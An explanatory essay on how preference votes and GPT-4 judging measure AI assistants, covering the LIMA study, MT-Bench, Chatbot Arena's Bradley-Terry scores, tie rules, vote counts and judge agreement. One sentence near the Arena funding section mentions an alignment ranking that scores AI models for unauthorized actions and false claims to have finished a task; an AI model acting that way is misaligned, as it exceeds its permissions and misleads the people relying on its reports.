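# The limits of human preference votes and GPT-4 judging as measures of an AI assistant's quality and safety

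## How preference evaluations work, with the LIMA study as an example

In a preference evaluation, a judge compares two AI assistants' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. The judge may be a person or another language model. An assistant's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins against another assistant over a set of prompts. Developers use win rates to rank assistants and to choose between versions of a model, and researchers use them as evidence that one training method works as well as another. Preference evaluations spread quickly in 2023, when the usual model judge was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

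In May 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues described LIMA, an assistant they had built with only 1,000 training examples, in a paper also called *LIMA*. Judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and the researchers used results like this one to draw a broad conclusion about how little training an assistant needs. Whether the percentage supports that conclusion depends on how each comparison works.

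### Why open-ended answers have no key

Most tests of language models before 2023 asked questions with short, fixed answers. MMLU, one of the most widely used, is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. A program marks it by comparing the letter the model chose with the answer key.

Checking a response against a model answer doesn't work when the task is open-ended. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a test question that asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A program could check the first letter of each sentence, but not whether the post is engaging. There is no model answer to compare it with, because thousands of different posts would do and two good ones might hardly share a phrase. Older automatic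 measures such as BLEU and ROUGE fail for the same reason, since they score a text by how much its wording overlaps with a reference text.

Tests with an answer key also missed something that users noticed. Zheng and colleagues took LLaMA-7B, which had only learned to continue text, and trained it further on about 3,000 conversations between people and a chatbot. Its MMLU score barely moved, from 35.2 to 37.3, but its average score on open-ended questions, which GPT-4 graded out of ten, rose from 2.74 to 5.95. The gap could reflect a failure of MMLU, which does not measure whether a model answers questions in a usable way, but it may also be a reason for caution about GPT-4's grades, since the extra training seems to have taught the model a style that GPT-4 grades highly and very little else. Zheng and colleagues partly accept both interpretations and recommend using the two kinds of test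 together.

Judges can grade open-ended answers by giving each one a mark out of ten or by comparing answers in pairs. Comparing is often easier, because a judge who cannot decide whether an essay deserves a six or a seven can often say which of two essays is better. Zheng and colleagues add that single marks may miss small differences, and that they are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. However, the number of comparisons grows quickly as models are added. With n models there are n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so six models make 15 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and each pair has to be compared on the whole set of prompts.

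### One comparison, from prompt to verdict

In each comparison in the LIMA study, a crowd worker saw a prompt with two models' answers below it, labelled A and B. The instructions asked the worker to imagine having a super-intelligent AI assistant and needing help with the question. The worker then chose whether A was significantly better, B was significantly better, or neither was. Only this choice counted toward the result, so a worker who noticed a wrong date in one answer and a cold tone in the other would have to combine both observations into one verdict.

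Zhou and colleagues told annotators to imagine they were the person who had asked the question, because the annotators had not asked it themselves. On public voting sites, by contrast, the voter writes the prompt and so at least knows what the answer was for.

A model judge gets the same material as text. Under the standard instructions that Zheng and colleagues published, the model must act as an impartial judge and choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. It should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but the instructions don't specify how to weigh them. It is also meant to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The user's question and the two answers follow, with markers showing where each begins and ends. The model has to write a short comparison, then finish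 with a letter in double square brackets, A or B for the winner or C for a tie, so that a script can record the verdict. Because the order of the answers can still sway the result, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the answers swapped, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

The standard instructions give the judge no correct answer or source to check against, so it compares the two answers using only what it learned in training. For mathematics, Zheng and colleagues also tried a version that includes a reference solution.

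An example from the same paper shows what this method can and cannot measure. The question, taken from MMLU, is what happens if the US Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market. LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, a chatbot made by training LLaMA further on conversations, both answered correctly that the money supply increases. When asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA produced three nearly identical lines about increasing the money supply, while Vicuna wrote three tidy paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna, as almost anyone would.

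But Vicuna's paragraph on interest rates gets the effect of bond demand backwards. It states that when the Federal Reserve drives up demand for bonds, rates on mortgages and car loans may go up. Higher demand raises the price of bonds and lowers their yield, which tends to make borrowing cheaper. GPT-4's explanation nevertheless described the answer as relevant and accurate. Its preference for Vicuna's answer was reasonable because the other answer was useless, but winning the comparison doesn't mean the answer is correct.

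### The instruments of 2023, and Arena since then

An informal test made GPT-4 judging popular. In March 2023 the research group LMSYS released Vicuna and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of other chatbots. The announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), reported that Vicuna had more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and described the evaluation in a footnote as "fun and non-scientific".

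MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built as a more careful successor, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories ranging from writing and roleplay to mathematics and coding. AlpacaEval, another benchmark from the same year, limits the number of comparisons by having a model judge compare every model with one fixed opponent. Chatbot Arena used no fixed list of questions. Visitors to the site typed whatever they liked, saw answers from two anonymous models, and voted before learning which models they were. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

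Chatbot Arena has since become a large business. It changed its name to LMArena and then, in January 2026, to Arena. By late June 2026 it counted more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly users. The site ranks models by a score fitted to the votes, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. In the last week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall board with a score of 1,527 ± 10, based on 4,255 votes, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

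Since September 2025 the company has also sold evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. In its funding announcement, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. So the votes now help to shape new models as well as rank existing ones.

In October 2026, Arena said that it now measures factuality and the ability to carry out tasks, as well as which answers people like, according to the investment news site HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). What a new alignment ranking measures includes unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

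### What the LIMA study did

Developers train an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. In the second stage, developers train it on examples of good answers and often add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to give answers that people are predicted to prefer. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know how much the second stage contributes. They proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and the second stage mostly teaches it which style and format to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for the second stage.

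To test their idea, the LIMA researchers fine-tuned the version of Meta's pretrained model LLaMA that has 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 1,000 prompts with answers. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted the prompts to vary as much as possible and the answers to sound alike, in the voice of a helpful assistant. They used no reinforcement learning or human preference data.

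They then put 300 test prompts, most of which they had written themselves, to LIMA and to five rivals, and took one answer per prompt from each model. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with each rival's. Afterwards GPT-4 did the same job with the same instructions. The results from the crowd workers against four of the rivals were:

| Rival | What it was | LIMA's answer equal or preferred |
|---|---|---|
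| GPT-4 | OpenAI's best model, trained with RLHF | 43% |
| Claude | Anthropic's assistant, trained with feedback from an AI | 46% |
| Bard | Google's assistant | 58% |
| DaVinci003 | an earlier OpenAI model, trained with RLHF | 65% |

The fifth model compared with LIMA was a version of Alpaca that the researchers made by fine-tuning the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples. It did worse against LIMA than DaVinci003 did. The pattern was much the same when GPT-4 was the judge, and GPT-4 even picked LIMA's answer over its own 19% of the time. The table counts ties in LIMA's favour, so the first row means that the crowd workers clearly preferred GPT-4's answer in 57% of cases.

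Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining and need only a limited amount of fine-tuning data to produce high-quality answers. They added that LIMA was less robust than commercial assistants, and that an unlucky sample during generation or an adversarial prompt could often lead to a weak answer.

The comparison with Alpaca holds the pretrained model fixed and changes the fine-tuning data, so it is good evidence that these judges can prefer a model trained on 1,000 careful examples to one trained on 52,000 less careful ones. LIMA's other four competitors started from different pretrained models. LIMA's wins over DaVinci003 could therefore come from the thousand examples or from LLaMA being a better starting point. Testing LIMA against the same LLaMA model trained with RLHF would separate these explanations, but the study did not include that comparison.

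The researchers also ran smaller experiments on what makes fine-tuning data good, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. More varied prompts and better answers helped, but up to sixteen times as much data of the same kind did not. In these experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, graded each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 6. An answer that is insightful and complete but poorly organized gets a 5, while a 6 requires an easy-to-follow structure made explicit with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model could therefore go from 5 to 6 on formatting alone. This complicates experiments meant to support a theory about style, because the grade doesn't separate improvements in style from improvements in substance.

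### From the votes to the conclusion

Zhou and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning on so few examples was enough to compete with the state of the art. For the votes to support that as a statement about how good the assistants are, and not only about these 300 prompts, several things have to be true:

1. The votes reflect a real difference between the models, or a real closeness, and would come out much the same if the study were repeated.
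2. The prompts represent what people use assistants for.
3. The judge tracks quality, so that the answer a crowd worker or GPT-4 picks is usually the more correct and more useful one.
4. Quality in single replies carries over to tasks in which the assistant has to act, to the results of those actions, and to safety.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. A very large vote can establish which model people prefer and still use prompts that nobody would need answered. Judging single replies, even perfectly, doesn't measure what happens afterwards.

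The LIMA study also tested the model in ten live conversations, and in six of them it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 example dialogues to the training data cut the failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. That so few examples were enough fits the researchers' theory, but the votes on single replies had not revealed the problem.

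## What a win rate estimates: opponents, prompts and numbers of votes

A win rate describes how one model did against another on a given set of prompts, with given judges and a given rule for ties. Changing any of these can change the percentage, even if the model being evaluated stays the same. For example, crowd workers rated LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and equal to or better than DaVinci003's in 65%.

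To define the win rate exactly, imagine drawing a prompt at random from all the requests that matter for the question at hand. Models A and B each write an answer, and a judge drawn at random from some population compares them. A's win rate against B is then

W = P(A wins) + c × P(tie)

where P stands for probability and c is the credit that A gets for a tie, usually 0, ½ or 1. Nobody can try every prompt on every judge, so researchers take a sample of each, and the percentage they publish is an estimate of W. The estimate can miss because the sample is too small. It can also miss because the prompts or the judges differ from the ones that matter, and collecting more votes of the same sort doesn't help with that.

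### What a tie is worth

Zhou and colleagues gave LIMA full credit for ties, so the 43% against GPT-4 is a mixture of outright wins and draws. Suppose that a quarter of the comparisons were ties. This is a plausible figure, because when GPT-4 did the judging it chose LIMA's answer outright 19% of the time. LIMA would then have won 18% of the comparisons and lost 57%, and the same votes would give these win rates:

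| Rule for ties | LIMA | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 43% | 82% |
| Half credit | 30.5% | 69.5% |
| Ties left out | 24% | 76% |
| No credit | 18% | 57% |

All four rows correctly describe the same votes, but a reader who sees 43% will probably imagine a closer contest than one who sees 24%. Half credit for ties has the advantage that the two models' rates add up to 100%. Whatever the true number of ties, LIMA's rate against GPT-4 under that rule is between 21.5% and 43%.

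The rule for counting ties can even change which model seems to be ahead. Crowd workers rated LIMA's answers equal to or better than Bard's in 58% of comparisons and chose Bard's outright in the other 42%. Zhou and colleagues report that people typically preferred Bard's answers to LIMA's, so LIMA's outright wins must have been below 42% and ties above 16%. LIMA therefore scores 58% against Bard if ties count as wins, but less than 50% if they get half credit.

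Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, so a tie pulls the two models' scores together. This makes sense if people declare ties when two models are about equally strong. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested that assumption on about 160,000 comparisons from three Arena datasets, of which 30 to 40% were ties. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. When they skipped the update after a tie, predictions improved on average under all four rating systems they tried, by a relative 0.5 to 3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

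GPT-4.1 also scored 3,000 of the prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings hardly affected the chance of a draw. The improvement in prediction is small, and GPT-4.1's scores are a rough measure of difficulty, but the finding is plausible, because a weak assistant and a strong one will tie if someone asks for the capital of France.

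If ties mostly come from easy questions, adding easy questions to the prompt set would raise LIMA's "equal or preferred" percentage without any improvement in LIMA.

### How much 300 prompts can show

Suppose for now that LIMA's 300 test prompts were independent random draws from the requests that matter. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is √(p(1−p)/n) for a proportion p from n comparisons. With p = 0.43 and n = 300, it is about 2.9 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 37% to 49%.

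That interval stays below 50%, so even with every tie counted for LIMA, the votes are fairly good evidence that the crowd workers preferred GPT-4's answers more often than not. They are much weaker evidence about whether Claude was an easier opponent than GPT-4, because LIMA's scores of 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4 differ by only nine comparisons on 300 prompts.

Each model answered each prompt only once. LIMA generated its answers with some randomness, so a second run would have produced different text. The interval from 37% to 49% allows for this, because each comparison includes its own random answers. But one answer per prompt can't show whether LIMA would match or beat GPT-4 every time on 43% of the prompts and never on the others, or would have a 43% chance on every prompt. Both would produce the same win rate, but in the first case LIMA would be dependable for some kinds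 of request and consistently worse than GPT-4 for others, while in the second it would often be worth asking again.

Sampling several answers per prompt would distinguish these cases. Zhou and colleagues sampled five per prompt in their smaller experiments on training data, but not in the comparison with the commercial assistants. They warned that an unlucky sample could often lead to a weak answer, which suggests that the variation between answers to the same prompt was not negligible.

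### Turning votes into scores

A table with a separate win rate for every pair of models would be no use to anyone choosing an assistant. Arena instead gives each model one number, using a method that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their strengths, θ:

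P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

A program looks for the set of strengths under which the votes that people actually cast would have been most probable. Arena then converts the strengths to a scale borrowed from chess, on which the formula for two scores R becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

Only differences between scores matter, because adding 100 points to every model's score would not change any predicted win rate. Arena fixed the scale by assigning a score of 1,114 to Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model. A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64% of the decisive votes between them, and a model with a 10-point lead about 51.4%.

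Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which updates scores after every game and gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who improve and decline. In December 2023, the site switched to fitting the scores to all the votes at once. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explained that most language models stay the same from one day to the next, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter. The new method gave more stable scores and better estimates of their uncertainty. LMSYS added that the assumption fails if a company changes a model it hosts, which it can do without notice.

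Uneven numbers of votes can also make rankings inaccurate. The University of Michigan's *Why AI leaderboards are inaccurate and how to fix them* describes a test of several rating systems against held-back votes. In that test, Bradley-Terry rankings could be accurate, but only when every model had been in a similar number of comparisons, and a new model with few votes could look stronger than it was. LMArena has since added a reweighting step for models with few votes to Arena-Rank, the open-source code behind its leaderboards.

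A score also averages over very different requests, and it predicts individual votes only modestly well. In the largest of the three datasets that Tang and colleagues used, Bradley-Terry scores correctly predicted about 61% of the votes that had a winner, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### How many votes a small lead needs

Leads at the top of the board are often tiny. On a list of models by price that Arena published in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 1,506 points, its Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had 1,500. The number of votes it takes to confirm leads like these follows from a standard formula, which Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applies to preference evaluations:

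n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / 4δ²

Here δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, with ties left out. The value of z₁ depends on the accepted false-alarm rate, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the probability of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%. For a 10-point lead, δ is 0.0144, and the formula gives about 9,500 votes.

| Lead in points | Expected share of decisive votes | Votes for 80% power |
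|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | about 950,000 |
| 6 | 50.9% | about 26,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 9,500 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 380 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 100 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. These figures are for direct contests between the two models. Arena also estimates each model's strength from contests with other models, but this takes more votes. Establishing a 10-point lead that way would require about 19,000 decisive votes for each model against opponents of similar and known strength.

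Few models get that many votes soon after they appear. When Gemini 4 Carbon led the board in the last week of November 2026, IT之家 gave its margin of error as ±10 points on 4,255 votes. This is close to the expected value, because a win rate based on 4,255 votes against equal opponents is accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points, which near 50% corresponds to roughly 10 points on the scale.

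Since November 2025, Arena has published a range of possible ranks beside each model's rank on its leaderboard. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. If Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.2 each had a margin of ±5, any of the three could be first or third among them, which the order of the names alone doesn't show.

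Lee also examined how often real comparisons are this close. The Chatbot Arena data included 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each. In the median pair, the better model won about 82% of the time, but in six pairs (18%) the win rate was within 10 percentage points of an even split. A typical pair among those six would need about 500 votes for a power of 90%. Close pairs were about as common in a dataset of image preferences (14%) and much more common in a dataset of generated code (41%), even though the people judging the code could see what happened when it ran.

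These are best-case figures because Lee leaves out ties, assumes that votes are independent and looks only at pairs that had already attracted many votes. The proportion of close contests is also uncertain because it is based on only 34 pairs.

To reduce the number of votes needed, an evaluator might first collect a few on each type of prompt and then collect the rest on the types where the models differ most. Lee proves that when the difference is spread thinly over many types of prompt, no such strategy does substantially better than distributing the votes in proportion. In a replay of real MT-Bench votes, where the differences were sometimes more concentrated, the two-stage strategy raised the average power only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

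Lee sensibly advises running a small pilot first. If a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, the formula gives about 730 votes for the full study. But a pilot of this size is very imprecise. Its result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 42% to 70%, so the full study could need fewer than 100 votes or many thousands.

If a test on 300 decisive votes finds no significant difference between two assistants, that does not show they are equally good. A test of that size has 90% power only when the true win rate is at least about 59%. If one assistant won 55% of the time, a lead of about 35 Arena points, the test would probably miss the difference.

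### How two votes changed the top model

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues at MIT and IBM (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted all the scores. The changes they report are real because they come from the refitted scores, but the method could miss even smaller sets of votes that would change the top model.

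Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In both of the removed votes, one of these models had lost to a much weaker one, Vicuna-13B in 43rd place and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in 45th. Such upsets have a large influence because, in the Bradley-Terry fit, each vote affects a model's score in proportion to how far the result was from the prediction. A loss to an opponent that the model should beat nine times in ten differs from the prediction by 0.9 of a win, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent.

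Huang and colleagues searched the whole dataset for the two votes whose removal would most change the ranking. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. Each model had thousands of votes, so removing two moves a score by only a fraction of a point, and the top two models must have been almost level to begin with. The study shows that the votes barely separated those two models, and it gives no evidence that the model ranked 43rd might really be the best.

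Confidence intervals don't entirely remove this sensitivity to a few votes. Huang and colleagues also tested rankings based on these intervals, and in some datasets the sole leader lost that status after they removed a small fraction of the votes. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior researcher, said in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that such votes might come from people who misclicked or weren't paying attention. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, but such a filter can't identify one careless click by an otherwise normal user.

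MT-Bench's ranking was much sturdier. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%, before Claude replaced GPT-4 at the top. They suggest that this is because MT-Bench uses carefully written questions and expert judges. That may be part of the reason, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. MT-Bench covered only six models, and a large lead is hard to overturn however the votes were collected. The same method changed the top team in a basketball dataset after removing 17 of 109,892 games, so a ranking can be fragile for reasons unrelated to question quality.

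Lee also favours curated question sets, arguing that their results vary less from one prompt to the next. For the same pairs of models, the variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high on Arena as on MT-Bench. Some of this difference arises because almost every Arena prompt occurs only once for a given pair, so its win rate is either 0 or 100%, whereas several votes on an MT-Bench question average out to something in between. In Lee's figures, the median winner took a smaller share of decisive votes on MT-Bench (78.5%) than on Arena (82%), though the two datasets contain different pairs.

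### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Bradley-Terry scores place all models on a single line, so they can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Sensible voters can produce such a cycle. Suppose one voter ranks the three models' answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. A Bradley-Terry fit would give the three models equal scores and predict an even split for every pair, although one model in each pair wins 67% of the votes.

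A single model judge can also contradict itself. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, ICML 2025), GPT-4 Turbo compared three models' answers to the AlpacaEval prompts in pairs. Its verdicts contradicted one another on about 4 to 6% of the prompts when at least one of the models was much better than the next, and on about 8% when all three were close in quality. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the figure was 21 to 23% whichever models it compared.

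The higher figure is close to the 25% expected from coin tosses, since two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are cycles. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not tell better answers from worse ones and mostly followed biases, such as a preference for answers in one position. They also found that position bias explains only some of GPT-4 Turbo's cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier researchers tried six versions of the instructions, with limited improvement.

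Most of these contradictions cancel out in the averages. When Xu and colleagues compared 20 models over the whole prompt set, showing each pair of answers in both orders, they found no cycles between the models' overall win rates. But the rankings still depended on the opponent. GPT-4o ranked above GPT-4 Turbo when AlpacaEval's fixed opponent was Llama 3 70B, and below it when the opponent was Claude 3 Opus. With Llama as the opponent, GPT-4o led by about one percentage point, so sampling error may account for some of the reversal. Still, a developer who can choose the opponent has some influence over the ranking.

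Xu and colleagues recommend having every model play every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results. This modestly raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, from 95.0% to 96.4%, but a new model then has to face every model already on the list instead of a single opponent. They also describe a tournament that needs fewer matches because it keeps pairing the new model with opponents near its estimated level. On a list of a hundred models, the new model would face about seven.

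LIMA's table of results likewise reports how LIMA did against five opponents, but not how those opponents did against one another. The study didn't directly test the order its percentages suggest, from GPT-4 down to Alpaca.

### The prompts are a sample too

The interval from 37% to 49% depends on treating LIMA's test prompts as random draws from the requests that matter, and they weren't. Zhou and colleagues split into two groups, and each group wrote 250 prompts inspired by their own interests or their friends'. One group's prompts went into the training and development sets. The other group's prompts were used for testing, and 230 remained after the researchers removed some problematic ones. The researchers picked the other 70 test prompts by hand from the titles of popular posts on the Reddit forum AskReddit.

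Most of the test came from a handful of AI researchers. The prompts were short, averaging around 30 tokens, or a sentence or two. People who use an assistant to check a contract or summarize a long report send very different requests.

Separate groups wrote the training and test prompts for LIMA, which should at least have kept the test from resembling the training data too closely. However, LIMA acknowledges in a footnote that the groups had significant contact before writing the data, and that the resulting shared assumptions are visible in it. Of 50 test prompts examined closely, 43 had a training example with a somewhat related format. LIMA's rivals were not trained on examples from these writers, although the commercial assistants may have trained on millions of real user requests.

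The researchers tested LIMA on 20 prompts unlike anything in its training data, seven they already had and 13 they added, and graded the answers themselves. LIMA failed on 20% of them, compared with 12% of the original 50 prompts, and the researchers concluded that it seemed to generalize well. But 20% of 20 is four failures, and the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 44%. A test this small could detect only a large decline. LIMA's safety test was also small, with 30 prompts.

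More votes on the same prompts would not fix any of this. If an evaluator uses m prompts and collects k independent votes on each, the variance of the estimated win rate is roughly

(variance between prompts) / m + (variance between votes on the same prompt) / (m × k)

As k grows, the second part shrinks towards zero and the first does not change. For a typical pair of models on MT-Bench, Lee puts the variance between prompts at 0.066. With 80 questions, this leaves a margin of about 6 percentage points in each direction however many people vote on each question, and only adding questions would reduce it.

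Adding prompts helps only if they are representative of real requests. Suppose that 30% of real requests involve long documents but the prompt set contains none. A model that wins 55% of the time on short requests and 40% on long ones has a true win rate of 50.5%. The evaluation will give 55%, and using ten times as many short prompts will only make that wrong estimate more precise. The standard error does not reflect this bias, because it measures how much the estimate would vary over repeated samples from the same source.

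### Whose requests Arena collects

Many of these objections have less force against Arena, because its prompts come from users with questions of their own and new ones arrive all the time. In the data that Lee examined, more than 99.9% of the prompts for a given pair of models occurred only once, so repeated votes on a small set of questions are hardly a problem. Developers also can't train a model on future prompts, although they can test private versions on the site before a release.

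The requests also vary widely. LMSYS sorted 50,000 early prompts by topic and found topics ranging from role-playing and story writing to programming advice. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the research paper about the site, analyzed the prompts and votes to check their diversity and quality. Arena clearly covers a wider range of requests than 300 prompts from a group of researchers and a Reddit forum.

But its users are people who choose to visit a site for comparing chatbots and vote there. The site has more than 10 million visitors a month, but they are not a random sample of people who use AI assistants. Someone with a confidential contract has a good reason not to paste it into a public website that releases some of its data to researchers. People who only use an assistant inside their employer's software may never visit the site. Difficult professional questions are also rare. When LMArena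 introduced a leaderboard for expert prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of all prompts qualified, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, so a model could be much better for specialists and gain very little in the overall ranking.

The mix of users and prompts also changes over time. In 2023, LMSYS noticed that the March version of GPT-4 had 1,201 points and the June version 1,152, a gap that corresponds to the March version winning 57% of decisive votes. The March version had left the site when the June version arrived, so the two had faced different voters, different prompts and partly different opponents. LMSYS couldn't tell from the ratings alone whether people preferred the older version or the gap came from these differences. It brought the March version back to check, and after 1,000 new votes that version was still doing well, which suggests that the preference was real.

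Arena's own decisions also change the mix of prompts. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models, and since May those votes have counted towards the rankings. According to Arena, these prompts tend to be longer and harder and to involve more coding, and they follow an earlier conversation. The new votes were also biased. People favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added terms to its Bradley-Terry fit to correct for both biases. The change probably brought the prompts closer to everyday use, but a model's score can move from one spring to the next because the mix of prompts has changed.

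## What it means that GPT-4 agrees with people

Ranking two closely matched assistants can take thousands of votes, which are slow and expensive to collect from people. GPT-4's verdicts were cheaper, and researchers came to accept them largely because GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Zhou and colleagues relied on the same kind of evidence when they used GPT-4 as a second judge of LIMA.

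### The agreement studies of 2023

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's votes with those of two groups of people. The first group was 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers that six models gave to MT-Bench's two-turn questions. They had instructions similar to GPT-4's and could see a reference solution for some mathematics and reasoning questions. For the second group, the researchers drew 3,000 votes at random from Chatbot Arena.

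The agreement rate is the probability that two different judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

| Judges | All verdicts | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |

The MT-Bench rows cover the first turn of each conversation, and the second-turn figures are almost the same. The common claim that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time comes from the right-hand column, which excludes comparisons in which either judge found no winner (484 of 1,343 on MT-Bench). The published rates imply that GPT-4 and the human voter agreed on about a third of those 484.

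Leaving out ties also makes judges that often don't pick a winner look better. On the Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 83% of the time by this measure, close to GPT-4's 87%. But GPT-3.5 and the voter both picked a winner in only about half of the comparisons, while GPT-4 and the voter did so in 63%. With ties included, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 54% of the time, ten percentage points less than GPT-4.

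GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, but this doesn't make it a better judge than a person. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Any judge with typical tastes has this advantage. With ties left out, GPT-4 matched the majority human vote on each question 85% of the time, while a single person matched it 90% of the time. The 90% figure is probably a little high, because each person's own vote seems to have counted towards the majority.

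When GPT-4 disagreed with a person's vote, the researchers also showed that person its explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of them had presumably missed something, but they saw an argument for only one of the two answers, so the experiment can't distinguish people who noticed a mistake from people who were just persuaded by the explanation.

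The agreement test in the LIMA study was much smaller, with only 50 comparisons. Zhou and colleagues gave a pair of judges one point for the same verdict, half a point if exactly one of them called a tie, and nothing otherwise. Agreement was 82% between crowd workers, 78% between researchers, 78% between GPT-4 and the crowd workers, and 79% between GPT-4 and the researchers. Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was on a par with human annotators. The figures are compatible with that conclusion, but each has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so they are also compatible with GPT-4 being noticeably worse than a person.

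The half points also make the scores look high. Two judges who picked A, B or a tie at random would agree a third of the time and earn half a point in the four ninths of cases where exactly one of them called a tie, for a score of 56%.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, written κ, is the usual way to allow for lucky agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate, and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each judge gives each verdict. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

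Suppose two judges compare 100 pairs of answers without using ties, and each picks answer A half the time. By chance they would agree on about 50 pairs. If they agree on 85, they have reached 35 of the 50 possible agreements beyond chance, so κ is 0.70. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports similar figures for people and a model judge deciding whether responses broke a given rule. They agreed on 86.7% of the responses, a κ of 0.71, while pairs of people agreed on 88.9%, a κ of 0.76.

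The same agreement rate can mean much less when one verdict is very common. If each judge picks A on 90 of the 100 pairs, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Agreeing on 85 then gives a κ of only 0.17.

Assuming every verdict is equally likely, the correction turns GPT-4's 85% agreement on MT-Bench without ties into a κ of about 0.70, and its 66% with ties into about 0.49. The corresponding values for two people are 0.62 and 0.45. The same arithmetic reduces LIMA's 78% to about 0.50 and its 82% to about 0.60. After the correction, GPT-4 still agrees with people about as well as another person does, but people's agreement with each other on these questions is moderate.

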